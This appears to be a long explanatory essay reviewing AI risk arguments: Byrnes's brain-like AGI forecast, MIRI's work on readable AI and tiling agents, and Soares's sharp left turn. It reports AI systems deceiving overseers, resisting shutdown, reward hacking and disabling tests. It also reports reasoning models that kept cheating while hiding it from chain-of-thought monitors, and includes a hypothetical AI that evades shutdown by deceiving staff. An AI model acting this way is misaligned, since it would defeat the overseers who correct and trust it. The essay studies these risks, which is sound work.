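Byrnes thinks a small team may still write AGI from an insight. He thinks language models are the wrong kind of AI and will never become superintelligent, however much companies add to them. He expects a different kind, which he calls brain-like AGI, to replace them, probably between 2030 and 2050. He counts an AI as AGI only if it could found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help.

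Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and he thinks it runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout. With this same design, humans learned to farm, write software and build rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. Nobody knows how the algorithm works, so Byrnes concludes that at least one powerful learning algorithm is left to discover, and that it must be fairly simple because it has to fit in the genome.

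He guesses that someone with this algorithm could train a human-level AI from scratch on about one gaming graphics card, using a thousandth of the computing power used to train the language models of 2022. Based on GPT-4 and the price above, the training would cost about $13,000. In practice, he expects researchers to use perhaps ten data-centre chips for a couple of weeks. Tens of thousands of people or groups could then do it, and a government that monitored every giant data centre would probably miss them.

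Byrnes also expects that getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence would take very little work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, his upper limit for the length of this stage. He says that *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, has millions of person-years of research between the same two points.

This estimate relies on a difference in how the two kinds of AI learn. A language model learns a great deal by imitating people, so it becomes useful early but then, Byrnes argues, struggles to get much beyond what people know. Brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did with board games. His example is deaf children in Nicaragua, who created a grammatical sign language without being taught one. By the time a system with that ability can do anything language models can't,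 it has already solved most of the problem, so making it much smarter than people should take little more than extra training and some tuning. His argument doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, which he thinks Yudkowsky gave too much weight, since an AI brilliant at AI research would already be brilliant at everything else.

The most detailed objection in the comments is that a bad version of the new algorithm would come first. It might need a thousand times as much computing power as the human brain, and people with large clusters would use it anyway. The commenter expects somebody to have automated big parts of AI research on such a cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Companies would probably also combine the new method with language models and imitation of human work, which would make the change more gradual.

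Byrnes doubted that adding imitation would help. He compared language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, which played decently until a better method overtook them. The commenter pointed out that this comparison supports the other side, because AlphaGo's successors needed vast computing resources, more than a small team would have, to beat the best humans.

Another commenter argued that evolution can keep an improvement only if it is useful at the time. If the brain's algorithm contains twenty innovations, each should therefore help without the rest, and a team that found a few would have a weak AGI and years of work ahead. Byrnes replied that these partial versions would be worse than language models, so they would impress nobody. He may be right, but that makes his forecast very hard to check in advance, because a lack of visible progress would not be evidence for or against it.

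Byrnes also addressed why nobody has found the algorithm already, given how much money it would be worth. He answered that mathematicians had not proved the Riemann hypothesis either, despite a $1 million prize, and that its proof might still turn out to be elegant. A proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI. This fits his view that an important idea can stay hidden for a long time. But he had also expected language models to help find the next kind of AI only as ordinary research tools, like a programming library. If AI can help settle a question that mathematicians had worked on since 1859, it may well help find a better learning algorithm too. Byrnes wrote that he might not care who found it, because the danger comes afterwards. But it matters a great deal for the small team, because the companies with the strongest models could set thousands of copies to work on the search and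 already own the clusters to test what they find.

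## Why did opaque trained networks raise the proponents' estimate of alignment difficulty?

Yudkowsky and his colleagues based their plan for a safe superintelligence on being able to look up an AI's goals in its code, which a team could have done if it had written the AI part by part. Companies instead produced capable AI by training networks that nobody could read. The original problem of making a superintelligence safe was still unsolved, and developers now also couldn't look up what their AI was trying to do.

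### The plan for an AI that people could read

No general method can work out what an arbitrary program does, or even whether it multiplies two numbers correctly. Engineers can still make chips that multiply reliably because, as Yudkowsky explained in his 2006 chapter, they deliberately use designs they understand. Similarly, a civil engineer doesn't have to work out whether every possible heap of steel would hold 30 tons, only to design one bridge that certainly will. Yudkowsky wanted the makers of an AI to take the same approach to its goals, using a design they understood.

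Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, described what programmers could hope to check about an AI. Someone who reads the code of the chess computer Deep Blue can't tell whether it will beat Garry Kasparov, but may be able to see that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones. Similarly, programmers might guarantee an AI's goal without being able to foresee its tactics. The guarantee also had to hold as the AI rewrote itself, perhaps through a million code changes in a row. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of spoiling the goal, a million changes would spoil it about 63% of the time, so ordinary testing would not be enough.

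A goal is reflectively stable if an AI that has it and can rewrite itself would choose to keep it. Yudkowsky's murder pill example gives the intuitive reason to expect this of most goals. The 2010 paper adds the condition that the AI must correctly predict the effects of its own changes.

Choosing the goal was a separate task, and Yudkowsky and colleagues did not think anyone could simply write down what people value. They suggested that an AI might learn it by watching people, asking them questions or scanning their brains. They also didn't want to fix an AI's morality permanently to that of one period, since an AI programmed with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

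Most of the mathematics concerned how an agent could keep its goal while rewriting itself. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* presents a 2013 draft on work by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, which Christiano helped refine at MIRI's workshops. They studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. If each agent has the same goal as the one before, the goal survives any number of rewrites.

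They soon ran into a difficulty with logic. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe, and it must decide whether to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it must prove that any action these axioms prove safe really is safe. Löb's theorem rules this out, because it shows that a consistent set of axioms can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it already proves. The AI therefore can't give blanket approval to a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does. It could approve one with weaker axioms, but then each generation would have weaker axioms than the last. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to trust a successor the Löbian obstacle.

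MIRI's first research agenda, in 2014, included tiling under the heading "highly reliable agent design", which *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) defines as making an agent that keeps pursuing the goals its makers designed it with. In the agenda, as quoted in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, MIRI warns that a reliable agent is beneficial only if its goals match human interests, and says that a way for agents to learn what to value is "vital".

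Researchers have made some progress on the logic. Soares found a solution to the original tiling problem by 2018. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle does not affect agents that reason with probabilities, and sketches basic tiling results for agents that choose whatever has the best expected outcome. However, all of this work assumes an agent whose goal can be stated as a formula, and nobody knows how to extract such a formula from a trained network.

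### What training takes away

Gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights a little at a time, needs only a score for each output. Engineers choose the score, but training does not copy it into the network as a goal. If a company trains a network to answer customers' questions and rewards it whenever a customer clicks "helpful", the network could learn the goal of solving the customer's problem, pleasing the customer, or getting the button clicked by any means available. It could also learn habits that usually earn a click, without having any single goal.

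In training, these networks would give almost the same answers and scores, so the company could not tell which one it had. They would start to behave differently from one another once they had new options, such as clicking the button themselves or convincing customers that a broken product works. The programmers of a seed AI would at least have known which goal they had chosen, even if it was the wrong one.

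In *AGI Ruin*, MIRI's 2022 list of reasons to expect failure, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knows how to use present methods to give a system a particular inner property or verify that it is there. Engineers can only score behaviour they can observe. His main example is evolution, which selected our ancestors strictly for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception. He also noted that human graders make predictable mistakes, so a network that learned exactly what earns a good grade would learn to exploit those mistakes.

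Good behaviour is also weaker evidence than it looks because an AI with unwanted goals might behave well to avoid being shut down or retrained. Yudkowsky and colleagues had already warned in 2010 that unsafe AIs might imitate benevolence until they were powerful enough to stop imitating it. Somebody could look for such pretence in the code of a readable design, but the makers of an opaque network have to rely mostly on its behaviour. Soares's sharp left turn concerns what happens to that behaviour when an AI's abilities grow far beyond training.

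In September 2021, in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky said he expected the world to face "a completely inscrutable model that would kill us all if turned up further". He thought nobody would know how to read its thoughts, and that training it on safe tasks people could check would not make a much smarter version safe. One participant replied that GPT would not kill everyone no matter how much computing power it got. Yudkowsky partly agreed, because he thought GPT-3 did not scale, but he expected AGI to look more like MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that did. Companies have since built reasoning models, whose answers improve with more computing time, so the distinction between GPT and MuZero is less reassuring than it was in 2021.

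The problem of keeping a goal also remained. A trained AI smart enough to revise its own thinking or design its successor could still end up with different goals. MIRI had also failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people switch it off and would not try to make them do so. That work was on idealized agents, so opacity did not cause the failure.

Yudkowsky still thought alignment was possible. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that turn out to work. But he doubted that researchers could find those ideas in time and get them right on the first attempt that mattered.

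### How MIRI's own research changed

MIRI tried for several years to avoid opaque networks altogether. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares described a programme, started the year before, that sought "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" as an alternative to gradient descent. The new method was meant to be as broadly applicable as gradient descent, but transparent from the start. He didn't want to return to symbolic AI, he wasn't trying to beat existing methods on speed or efficiency, and he didn't expect the algorithms to classify images any time soon. MIRI kept most of the details private.

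Soares wasn't working on the AI systems of the time because he thought that even with major progress in making them more robust, an AGI built on similar principles "would still be too opaque to align in practice". He also worried that researchers might create intelligence without understanding it, as evolution had.

Two years later he gave up on the programme, partly because the work was going too slowly given how soon he thought AGI might arrive. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* quotes him as saying that it had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He wasn't sure whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory was wrong. MIRI had no replacement ready and remained pessimistic about most other groups' proposals.

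MIRI continued to work on the older mathematical problems for a few more years. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), it then moved away from those as well, having become increasingly pessimistic that the work would produce significant results in time.

This history makes it hard to say how much of the pessimism came from opacity. By 2021, Yudkowsky had learned that capable AI would probably be hard to interpret, but also that it was coming sooner than he'd expected and that his institute's alternative hadn't worked. Having less time would have made alignment look less likely even if every network had been easy to interpret.

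### Was the conclusion the same in 2006?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, devotes a chapter to the idea that companies grow AIs rather than craft them, and argues that AIs will therefore have strange goals nobody chose. In *More Was Possible* (2025), Collier objected that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that people would craft AIs. In her account, he argued then that an AI's values would change suddenly and drastically while it improved itself. If that is still true, she wrote, it hardly matters how people built the older, weaker systems.

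Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that, as far as he remembered, this had never been the argument. He recalled the argument being that nobody knew how to write down the right values or specify a process that would arrive at them. He acknowledged the work on tiling but denied that unstable goals had ever been the whole problem.

The old texts support Harms on this point more than they support Collier. The 2010 paper says that most goals should be stable if the AI can predict the effects of its changes, which is nearly the opposite of saying that a shift is inevitable. But Collier did not invent the worry about drift, since MIRI would hardly have spent years on tiling if it had not considered drift a serious danger.

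Harms also passed on a remark Yudkowsky had made in conversation a few days earlier about the fragility of value, a thesis he had put forward on his blog in the 2000s. It holds that human values have many parts, and that a future lacking just one or two of them could be terrible. An AI might care about love, happiness, fun and novelty, for example, but not about freedom or music. Yudkowsky said the book did not press this point very hard because "we're not likely to get that kind of close miss" with current technology. He now expected that an AI would get some parts of human values roughly right in the situations it was trained on, but that the outcome it liked best of all those possible would be nowhere near what its makers had hoped for.

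The customer-service network illustrates the difference. The ordinary conversations with the highest ratings may well be the ones that helped people most, but the highest-rated outcome a superintelligence could bring about might not involve a customer at all. The worry about the fragility of value was that small errors would matter, which assumes developers can get an AI's goals nearly right. Yudkowsky set that worry aside because he had become more pessimistic, so its absence from the book is not a concession.

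At the end of the 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that he thought "mere fallible humans" could build Friendly AI, provided that they made creating AI an exact art. Collier's objection would be stronger if he had thought a designed AI was just as hopeless as an opaque one. Earlier in the chapter, he had complained that neural networks were opaque and that nobody could easily make them otherwise. He described a nightmare in which everyone's powerful, mature techniques were useless for Friendly AI unless somebody redid thirty years of work. He had therefore said in advance that success with opaque methods would be bad news.

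### When the news can raise the estimate

It is consistent for a forecaster to become more worried on learning that AI will come from trained networks if they think a network is harder to give the right goal than a designed AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they think makers have a 5 in 8 chance of giving a designed AI the right goal, but only a 1 in 8 chance with a trained network. Either kind of AI, if given the right goal, has a 4 in 5 chance of keeping it. A good outcome requires both steps, so its probability is 5/8 × 4/5 = 50% for a designed AI and 1/8 × 4/5 = 10% for a network. The risks of catastrophe are therefore 50% and 90%.

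Before knowing which kind will come first, the forecaster gives networks a 25% chance, the middle of the range Soares remembered giving deep learning in January 2015. The overall risk estimate is then 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 50% = 60%. It rises to 90% once it is clear that networks will come first. The table compares this forecaster with three others, and all the numbers are illustrative.

| View | Risk if designed | Risk if a network | Earlier chance of networks | Risk before | Risk after |
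|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks are worse | 50% | 90% | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Both are equally bad | 90% | 90% | 25% | 90% | 90% |
| Networks are worse, and were expected | 50% | 90% | 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Networks are safer | 50% | 30% | 25% | 45% | 30% |

The estimate rises only if the forecaster thinks trained networks are more dangerous than designed AI, and it rises very little if the forecaster already expected networks, as in the third row. Anyone who holds the top row's view must also accept that a designed AI would have lowered the risk from 60% to 50%. Someone who would have put the risk at 90% either way can still use opacity to explain to a newcomer why AI is dangerous, but can't claim that the success of networks raised the risk.

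Yudkowsky's chapter matches the direction of the top row, but he didn't put numbers on either risk, so nobody can check whether he changed his mind by the right amount. The bottom row matters too, because "networks" is only part of what people learned after 2012, and a forecaster has to account for the rest. The successful networks had learned from human writing, many now reason in ordinary words, and researchers have begun to find out what some of their weights do.

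### Training on human writing

Collier thinks growing AIs may count against MIRI's conclusion, because the most capable ones learn from text full of human values and ways of thinking. Their motives for acting against people's interests have not seemed very alien to her. Chatbots flatter users because flattery keeps them coming back. Even "Sydney", a Microsoft Bing chatbot persona notorious for trying to break up a journalist's marriage, behaved like a jealous ex-girlfriend. She added that such open hostility was extremely rare in ChatGPT, which had 700 million weekly users when she wrote.

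Harms doubted that anyone knew Sydney's motives, or that it had any. He also thought Collier rated current methods too generously, since one chatbot had called itself "MechaHitler" and coding models sometimes quietly disable the tests their code is supposed to pass.

Training on text seems to have solved much of one old problem. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues wondered how an AI could learn values too complicated for anyone to list. Language models now answer detailed questions about what people would find cruel, unfair or embarrassing. But an AI can know what people value without valuing it, just as a con artist can.

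Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's 2022 list that words are only the surface of human thought, and that a network can't directly copy the processes underneath because they never appear in the text. He argued that a network powerful enough to predict people well must contain some machinery for working people out, and he expected this machinery to be very alien. That may be right, but he inferred it from how the networks are made, not from observation. It also doesn't show that human writing has no effect on a network's goals. A model trained on billions of pages by people seems more likely to end up with something like a human motive than a program trained only on Go. However, companies now follow the text with a long stage of training on tasks such as programming, and the more of a model's behaviour comes from that stage, the smaller this advantage should be.

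### Reasoning in words

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people or other models can read these steps. *Safety Cases* (2024) ranks sixteen kinds of argument that a developer could use to show that an AI is safe. It places arguments from this readable reasoning among the top three for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems, although none of the sixteen got full marks.

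In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*). The monitor caught 95% of certain cheats when it could read the other model's reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the actions. The cheating model often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat.

A model's written reasoning can also omit what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions and examined the cases where a model used the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time, so a developer who relied on reading the reasoning would have missed most of them.

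Yudkowsky predicted in 2022 that training an AI to avoid thoughts flagged by a detector would partly reduce its bad thoughts and partly make them harder to detect. Baker and colleagues tried this by penalizing their model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the penalty was strong enough, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Developers can avoid this problem by not rewarding or penalizing what the reasoning says during training, but that takes restraint because the reasoning is often untidy or embarrassing.

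Readable reasoning might also disappear because something else works better. A model could pass long lists of numbers from one step to the next instead of words, a method known as neuralese. The AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's fictional takeover story thinks this way, and one commenter under Harms's essay called neuralese an extremely predictable next step.

In the 2021 discussion, a participant suggested that people could check an AI's arguments and proofs even if they could not have produced them. Yudkowsky answered that an untrustworthy superintelligence could write arguments that fooled its readers, so they would need a reason to trust it before relying on what it wrote. This is a good objection to relying on a superintelligence's written reasoning, but a much weaker one to reading the notes of models that are not yet that clever, including those that now help build their successors.

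### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers study a network's weights and internal activity to work out what it is computing. In 2021 Yudkowsky praised Chris Olah, a pioneer of this work, as exceptional for trying something that mattered, but predicted that he would get "far too little done far too late". He said researchers would be admiring a pattern in layer 47 when they needed to know whether the AI was plotting to kill them.

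The work has since gone well beyond patterns in single layers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku reached particular answers. When it added 36 and 59, one path approximated the sum while another computed the last digit. When asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the one, which the tracing showed was wrong. But the tracing gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then it captured only part of what the network was doing.

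Another Anthropic experiment came closer to Yudkowsky's question about plotting. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that graded it, then asked four teams to find this hidden aim without telling them what it was. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This is encouraging, although the teams knew that there was something to look for, and the model was not clever enough to resist a search.

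Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that even finding dangerous plans inside a network would not help much. If DeepMind found that its model was planning to kill everyone and refused to run it, a less careful company would still run its own two years later. The discovery also would not show anyone how to train a stronger network without such plans.

He may be underrating what people could do with the discovery. Clear evidence of such a plan could persuade governments and competitors who ignore theoretical arguments, and researchers could compare several training methods to see which produced fewer bad plans. They would have to make these comparisons sparingly, because each time they choose a method for its clean results, they run a small risk of choosing one that makes the plans harder to detect.

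## What is the sharp left turn, and does it stand without self-improvement?

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted that an AI's abilities will at some point start working in areas far beyond its training, and that by default its alignment will not extend to those areas. He calls that point the sharp left turn. A training method that produces well-behaved models today will help with superintelligence only if the good behaviour lasts beyond it.

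### The argument

Soares's scenario begins with a team whose AI becomes good enough at physics, bioengineering and psychology to threaten the world more or less by itself. Nobody has to train it for its most impressive feats. He notes that humans reached the Moon without evolution selecting for rocket engineering skill over many generations.

Soares thinks abilities spread this far because a model can learn the same habits of accurate thinking from very different kinds of training. A model that learns to test its assumptions while fixing a program can do the same on a chemistry problem. He compares this to arithmetic, which works the same way whatever people are counting. He describes good reasoning as an "attractor well", a state that a system tends to reach from many different starting points.

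The well has "a free parameter", which is the system's goal. Someone who wants to cure a disease and someone who wants to spread it both need true beliefs about it, so experience will correct both people's beliefs without bringing their aims closer together. Yudkowsky made the same point in *AGI Ruin*. Reality "hits back" at a wrong belief, because predictions based on it fail, but nothing comparable corrects a goal that scored perfectly in training and would be terrible anywhere else.

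Finally, Soares expects better reasoning to undo restraints that used to work. An AI that plans well will notice that it can't achieve much once it is switched off, so any habit of accepting shutdown that it learned in training will get in the way of its goal. He expects the habit to disappear, much as a pupil's mistakes in addition disappear once the pupil understands arithmetic.

This step is less certain than the comparison suggests. Accepting shutdown is a mistake only relative to some other goal, whereas a wrong sum is wrong whatever the pupil wants. If an AI wanted its makers to be able to correct it, better reasoning would make it better at staying correctable. Soares's conclusion therefore depends on training having produced only a habit of accepting shutdown, rather than a desire to be correctable.

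He illustrates the argument with OpenMind, an imaginary company that trains AIs in video games and simulations. Its AIs readily pursue objectives that the staff describe in English. The staff train them to let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown. They also train them not to strip-mine in Minecraft, as practice for limiting side effects. The AIs learn the right answers to moral questions, such as whether to poison the operator's opponent, as easily as they learn anything else. The staff conclude that alignment was easy.

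Then one of the AIs takes the turn. OpenMind had trained it not to talk itself into believing that bad situations were unlikely, and this lesson carries over to the real world because it is about being accurate. The training on accepting shutdown does not carry over, so the AI starts trying to avoid shutdown and will deceive the staff if that helps. Nothing in the games had shown that only the first lesson would last.

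Soares's real-life example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more copies of their genes. No ape could have understood the idea of spreading its genes, so selection instead produced drives that led to it, such as hunger and a liking for sex. When humans became able to understand the idea, they did not adopt it as their goal. They invented condoms, and they would resist anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with a calculation about reproduction.

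### What changes without self-improvement

This sequence doesn't require the AI to rewrite itself. Soares wrote in a footnote, "I'm not talking about recursive self-improvement." He meant intelligence general enough to be dangerous, "the sort of thing that humans have and chimps don't". An AI could reach that level through self-improvement, but humans overtook every other animal without understanding their own minds well enough to redesign them. The level humans passed is often called the generality threshold, above which a mind becomes competent in areas it never trained on.

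Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), explains how this differs from AI doing AI research. People 100,000 years ago had basically the same brains as people today, but they made stone tools and we make nuclear weapons. Humans got from one to the other by continuing to learn and passing on what they had learned. If early humans had instead deliberately bred cleverer children, that would have resembled an AI designing its successor.

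In the same month as his essay, Soares admitted that he or Yudkowsky had probably blurred this distinction. He now thought the important threshold was the one an AI reached first, whether that was the threshold for self-improvement or the one that separates humans from chimpanzees. He also acknowledged that there might be other thresholds nobody had foreseen.

Yudkowsky had drawn a similar distinction in a September 2021 exchange with Jaan Tallinn. He insisted that people making an AI more capable and the AI improving itself were separate events, even if they might happen at nearly the same time. He also thought that an AI whose parts were easier to test than a human brain's might reach the threshold for self-improvement while still in some sense less intelligent than a person. Tallinn thought there was a limit to how sharp that threshold could be, since human genes appeared to have ended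 up right at it.

In these terms, Soares's turn can happen on the slide, before any fall. The argument therefore stands without self-improvement, but it loses an explanation for why the change should be sudden, which is that each gain would speed up the next. Soares's claims about goals and restraints would apply whether the ability to reason in new areas arrived in one training run or over ten years. He relies mainly on what happened to humans to show that the turn will be sharp.

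### What human evolution can show

Members of DeepMind's alignment team broke the sharp left turn argument into separate claims. They treated three as essential: an AI's abilities will spread to many areas, alignment techniques that used to work will then fail, and people will be unable to step in because they either notice too late or can't find a remedy in time. They treated two more as optional: abilities will spread to all areas at once, and this will happen in a sudden jump.

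The claim that abilities will spread has held up well. One general training method now produces models that write programs, answer legal questions and help prove theorems. But companies also train models directly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so success there doesn't show that abilities spread to areas the models never trained on.

Byrnes thought in early 2025 that public models still lacked something important. He describes progress as a loop of producing ideas, picking out the good ones and building on them. Picking out the good ones is hard without an external check. A chess program can use the rules to determine who won, and an AI mathematician can use a proof checker. But human mathematicians built their subject without proof checkers, using a trained sense of which ideas are coherent, and people use the same sense in law, business and military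 strategy.

Byrnes joked at the time that an AI might have proved a long-standing conjecture by itself in the hours since he last checked the news. Even such a proof would not answer his question about the other fields, because mathematics is one of the few fields where an AI can find out for certain whether it is right.

The evidence for a sudden jump is weaker. Soares argues that natural selection is our only real example of a process developing intelligence, and that the capabilities it produced rose sharply when humans appeared. With machines, humans outdo every other animal in flying speed, altitude and the weight they can carry, among other measures. He knew the usual objections, including Hanson's old one that human culture made the difference, but chose not to answer them in the essay.

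Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, developed the objection about culture in more detail. When an animal dies, nearly everything it learned is lost, and its offspring inherit only genes. Humans became able to pass on ideas in bulk, so knowledge accumulated across generations. This enormous change came from removing a limit that AI training doesn't have, since a company can keep a model's weights and train its next model on most of what people have written. As Byrnes summarizes the argument, language models can already draw on accumulated knowledge as humans do, so Pope sees no reason to expect a similar jump from them.

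Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, replied that explaining one jump is no reason to stop citing evolution altogether, since that standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. He's right about the general rule, but Pope's explanation still greatly weakens Soares's example. If humans advanced so quickly because culture preserved a huge amount of learning that had been going to waste, then the only known sharp left turn came from fixing a problem that AI companies avoided from the start.

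Byrnes thinks Pope has explained only part of the loop. A model that has absorbed what people know but can't reliably judge new ideas still needs people to judge them. When a model can judge them itself, he expects it to go as far beyond present knowledge as we have gone beyond ancient Egypt. He would bet that this takes longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

DeepMind's team suggested other ways a jump could happen without an AI redesigning itself. One missing skill might hold a model back in many areas, so that gaining it would make all its other skills much more useful at once. For example, a model might realize that it is an AI in training and begin to plan with that in mind. A model with a permanent memory might also accumulate notes until they reached some critical point. These mechanisms are plausible, but they don't show that a jump is likely.

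In a comment under Soares's essay, Ngo objected to the comparison more generally. He argued that building AGI will resemble human evolution in some ways and differ in others, and that any alignment method that works will have to exploit a difference. For instance, natural selection could not look inside a brain or stop halfway to correct a mistake. Simply pointing to humans therefore doesn't show which methods will fail. Soares had acknowledged that people have a better chance than natural selection because they can foresee problems, but he was not hopeful about the existing proposals.

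Ngo also asked whether raising a child counts as an example of developing an intelligence. If it does, there are billions of examples, and many children keep much of what their parents taught them even after surpassing them in ability. But children are born with human drives, so this comparison makes AI alignment look too easy, roughly as the comparison with evolution may make it look too hard.

### Does alignment spread less far than ability?

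*Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (Millidge, 2024) argues the reverse of Soares's claim. Companies often train a model using a reward model, a network that scores its answers. Millidge noticed a passing remark in a research paper that reward models usually handle new cases better than the models they score. They do so even though they are often small additions to a large network and companies put little effort into training them, which suggests that judging answers is easier than producing them.

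He found the same pattern elsewhere. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. Uncertainty also does less harm to judgment than to ability. An AI unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it's bad and avoid it, but an AI unsure how to build a bridge can't build it. Byrnes illustrates this side of the argument with a super-plague, which he firmly opposes even though he doesn't know how to make one. People already have preferences about many things that nobody can do yet, so an AI that had learned those preferences would have guidance about such things well before it could do them.

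This is a good reason to expect capable AIs to know what people want, but Soares's claim is about what they will want themselves. He had answered a version of the objection in another footnote, where he wrote that chimpanzees are better than squirrels at following human cues, but that doesn't make an enhanced chimpanzee any more likely than an enhanced squirrel to give up hunger and eat only for the sake of its genes. Millidge acknowledged that he did not fully understand how to instil values in an AI that acts partly on learned habits, which is part of this gap. He also warned that a powerful model could find and exploit flaws in a weaker reward model.

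*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes Soares's case without relying on evolution. It describes a hypothetical model that has picked up a bad rule from its training data, that answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with a 2. Eventually the model uses the rule while designing a suspension bridge, and the simulated bridge does badly in a storm. The model looks for the error, finds it, and learns to ignore the rule. It does this without help because it needs correct logarithms to achieve its goals.

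Suppose that training was meant to make the model value kindness, but its graders also rewarded flattery. The model ends up valuing acts that seem kind, along with making people dependent on it. It may notice this, but no practical failure, such as a bridge collapsing, forces it to correct its values. It might drop the flattery, but it might equally drop the kindness or blend the two into something new, and it will make that choice using the values it already has.

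The essay also argues that training should often produce such flaws because training conditions are never quite what the engineers think they are. Even a faulty programming exercise tends to make a model cleverer, because the model has to reason around the fault, but the same fault can easily spoil its values. A model with humanlike concern for others might waste time considering whether ten million calculus problems are the best use of its efforts, and score worse than a model with a stranger goal that suits the work. None of this requires recursive self-improvement, since a clever model notices and fixes small mistakes all the time.

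This version is more convincing than the comparison with apes, because researchers can look for the same asymmetry in the models they have. It is less conclusive about a model whose actual goal is to have the values its makers intended. Such a model would treat its own flattery as an error and could ask its makers about it, so it would have an outside check much like the failing bridge. The essay accepts this but argues that somebody must first instill that goal, cleanly enough for it to override everything else. Nobody knows how cleanly this must be done, and the answer determines whether small flaws in alignment tend to grow or shrink.

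Soares also assumes that an AI able to do superhuman science will pursue its goals consistently enough to resist shutdown. Ngo asked why an AI wouldn't become a superb scientist long before it pursued goals that consistently. As he understood Yudkowsky, scientific reasoning and the consistent pursuit of goals have basically the same structure, so an AI that learns one learns the other. Ngo compared this to someone before the industrial revolution predicting that, because matter and energy are fundamentally the same, people would soon create superhuman amounts of matter, just as they would soon control superhuman amounts of energy. The premise about physics is true, but the prediction fails because making even a little matter takes an enormous amount of energy.

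If AI is similar, people might have years of excellent scientific help from systems with no strong tendency to resist correction, and could use some of that help to work on alignment. Ngo's analogy doesn't show that this will happen, but it does show that Soares needs a reason beyond a shared underlying structure to think the two abilities will arrive close together.

### How closely people supervise

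Byrnes thinks each side is right under different conditions. He replaces evolution with Ev, a fictional minor goddess who designed humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to spread their genes. She gave them pain so they would avoid injury, and a sweet tooth so they would eat sugary food. She tested the design in Africa, adjusted it until it worked well, and left. When she returned in 2025, she found ice cream, video games and birth control pills, and people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she had given them.

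Ev resembles an AI company more than evolution does, because she chose the drives deliberately and tested them. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace have also written about the evolution argument. As Byrnes summarizes their view, Ev ought to be fairly pleased, because humans have not gone extinct, most still want children, and their descendants may one day settle the universe. Byrnes thinks it is impossible to judge whether she would be pleased, since she is fictional and could have had any of several goals. He does conclude that she would be surprised, and that an AI company might be surprised too, perhaps less pleasantly.

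But an AI company does not have to go away for 100,000 years. People can review each new idea before an AI acts on it and tell the AI what they think, and Millidge's point that judging is easier supports this approach. If the AI instead goes through many rounds of discovery alone, it will keep meeting options that nobody considered during training, and Soares's worry becomes much more serious.

Byrnes doubts that close supervision will last. He is especially critical of plans for AI to make alignment research ten times faster, because he thinks a speed-up that large would require AIs that can already run the whole research loop without people. Such plans would then rely on the kind of AI they were supposed to make safe. Most code changes at Google DeepMind still needed human help in October 2026, so at least one leading company had not reached that stage. A steep fall in that share would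 matter more to Byrnes's argument than another rise in benchmark scores.

A commenter on his review was more optimistic because progress had been fairly gradual. The commenter argued that if each model is only 10% more capable than the last, alignment methods that work on one should usually work on the next, and developers can fix what they missed. Byrnes replied that the sharp left turn had not happened yet, so nobody could settle the question by observing the language models of the time.

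### Could anything count against it?

Byrnes's answer may make the theory seem unfalsifiable. Soares had already raised this objection to his own view in a footnote. He replied that he was naming in advance some results he would not count against his view, such as GPT answering moral questions as well as it answers any others. He expects scores on alignment tests to rise before the turn and give people a false sense of security. He admitted that this is inconvenient, because people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting him until it is too late.

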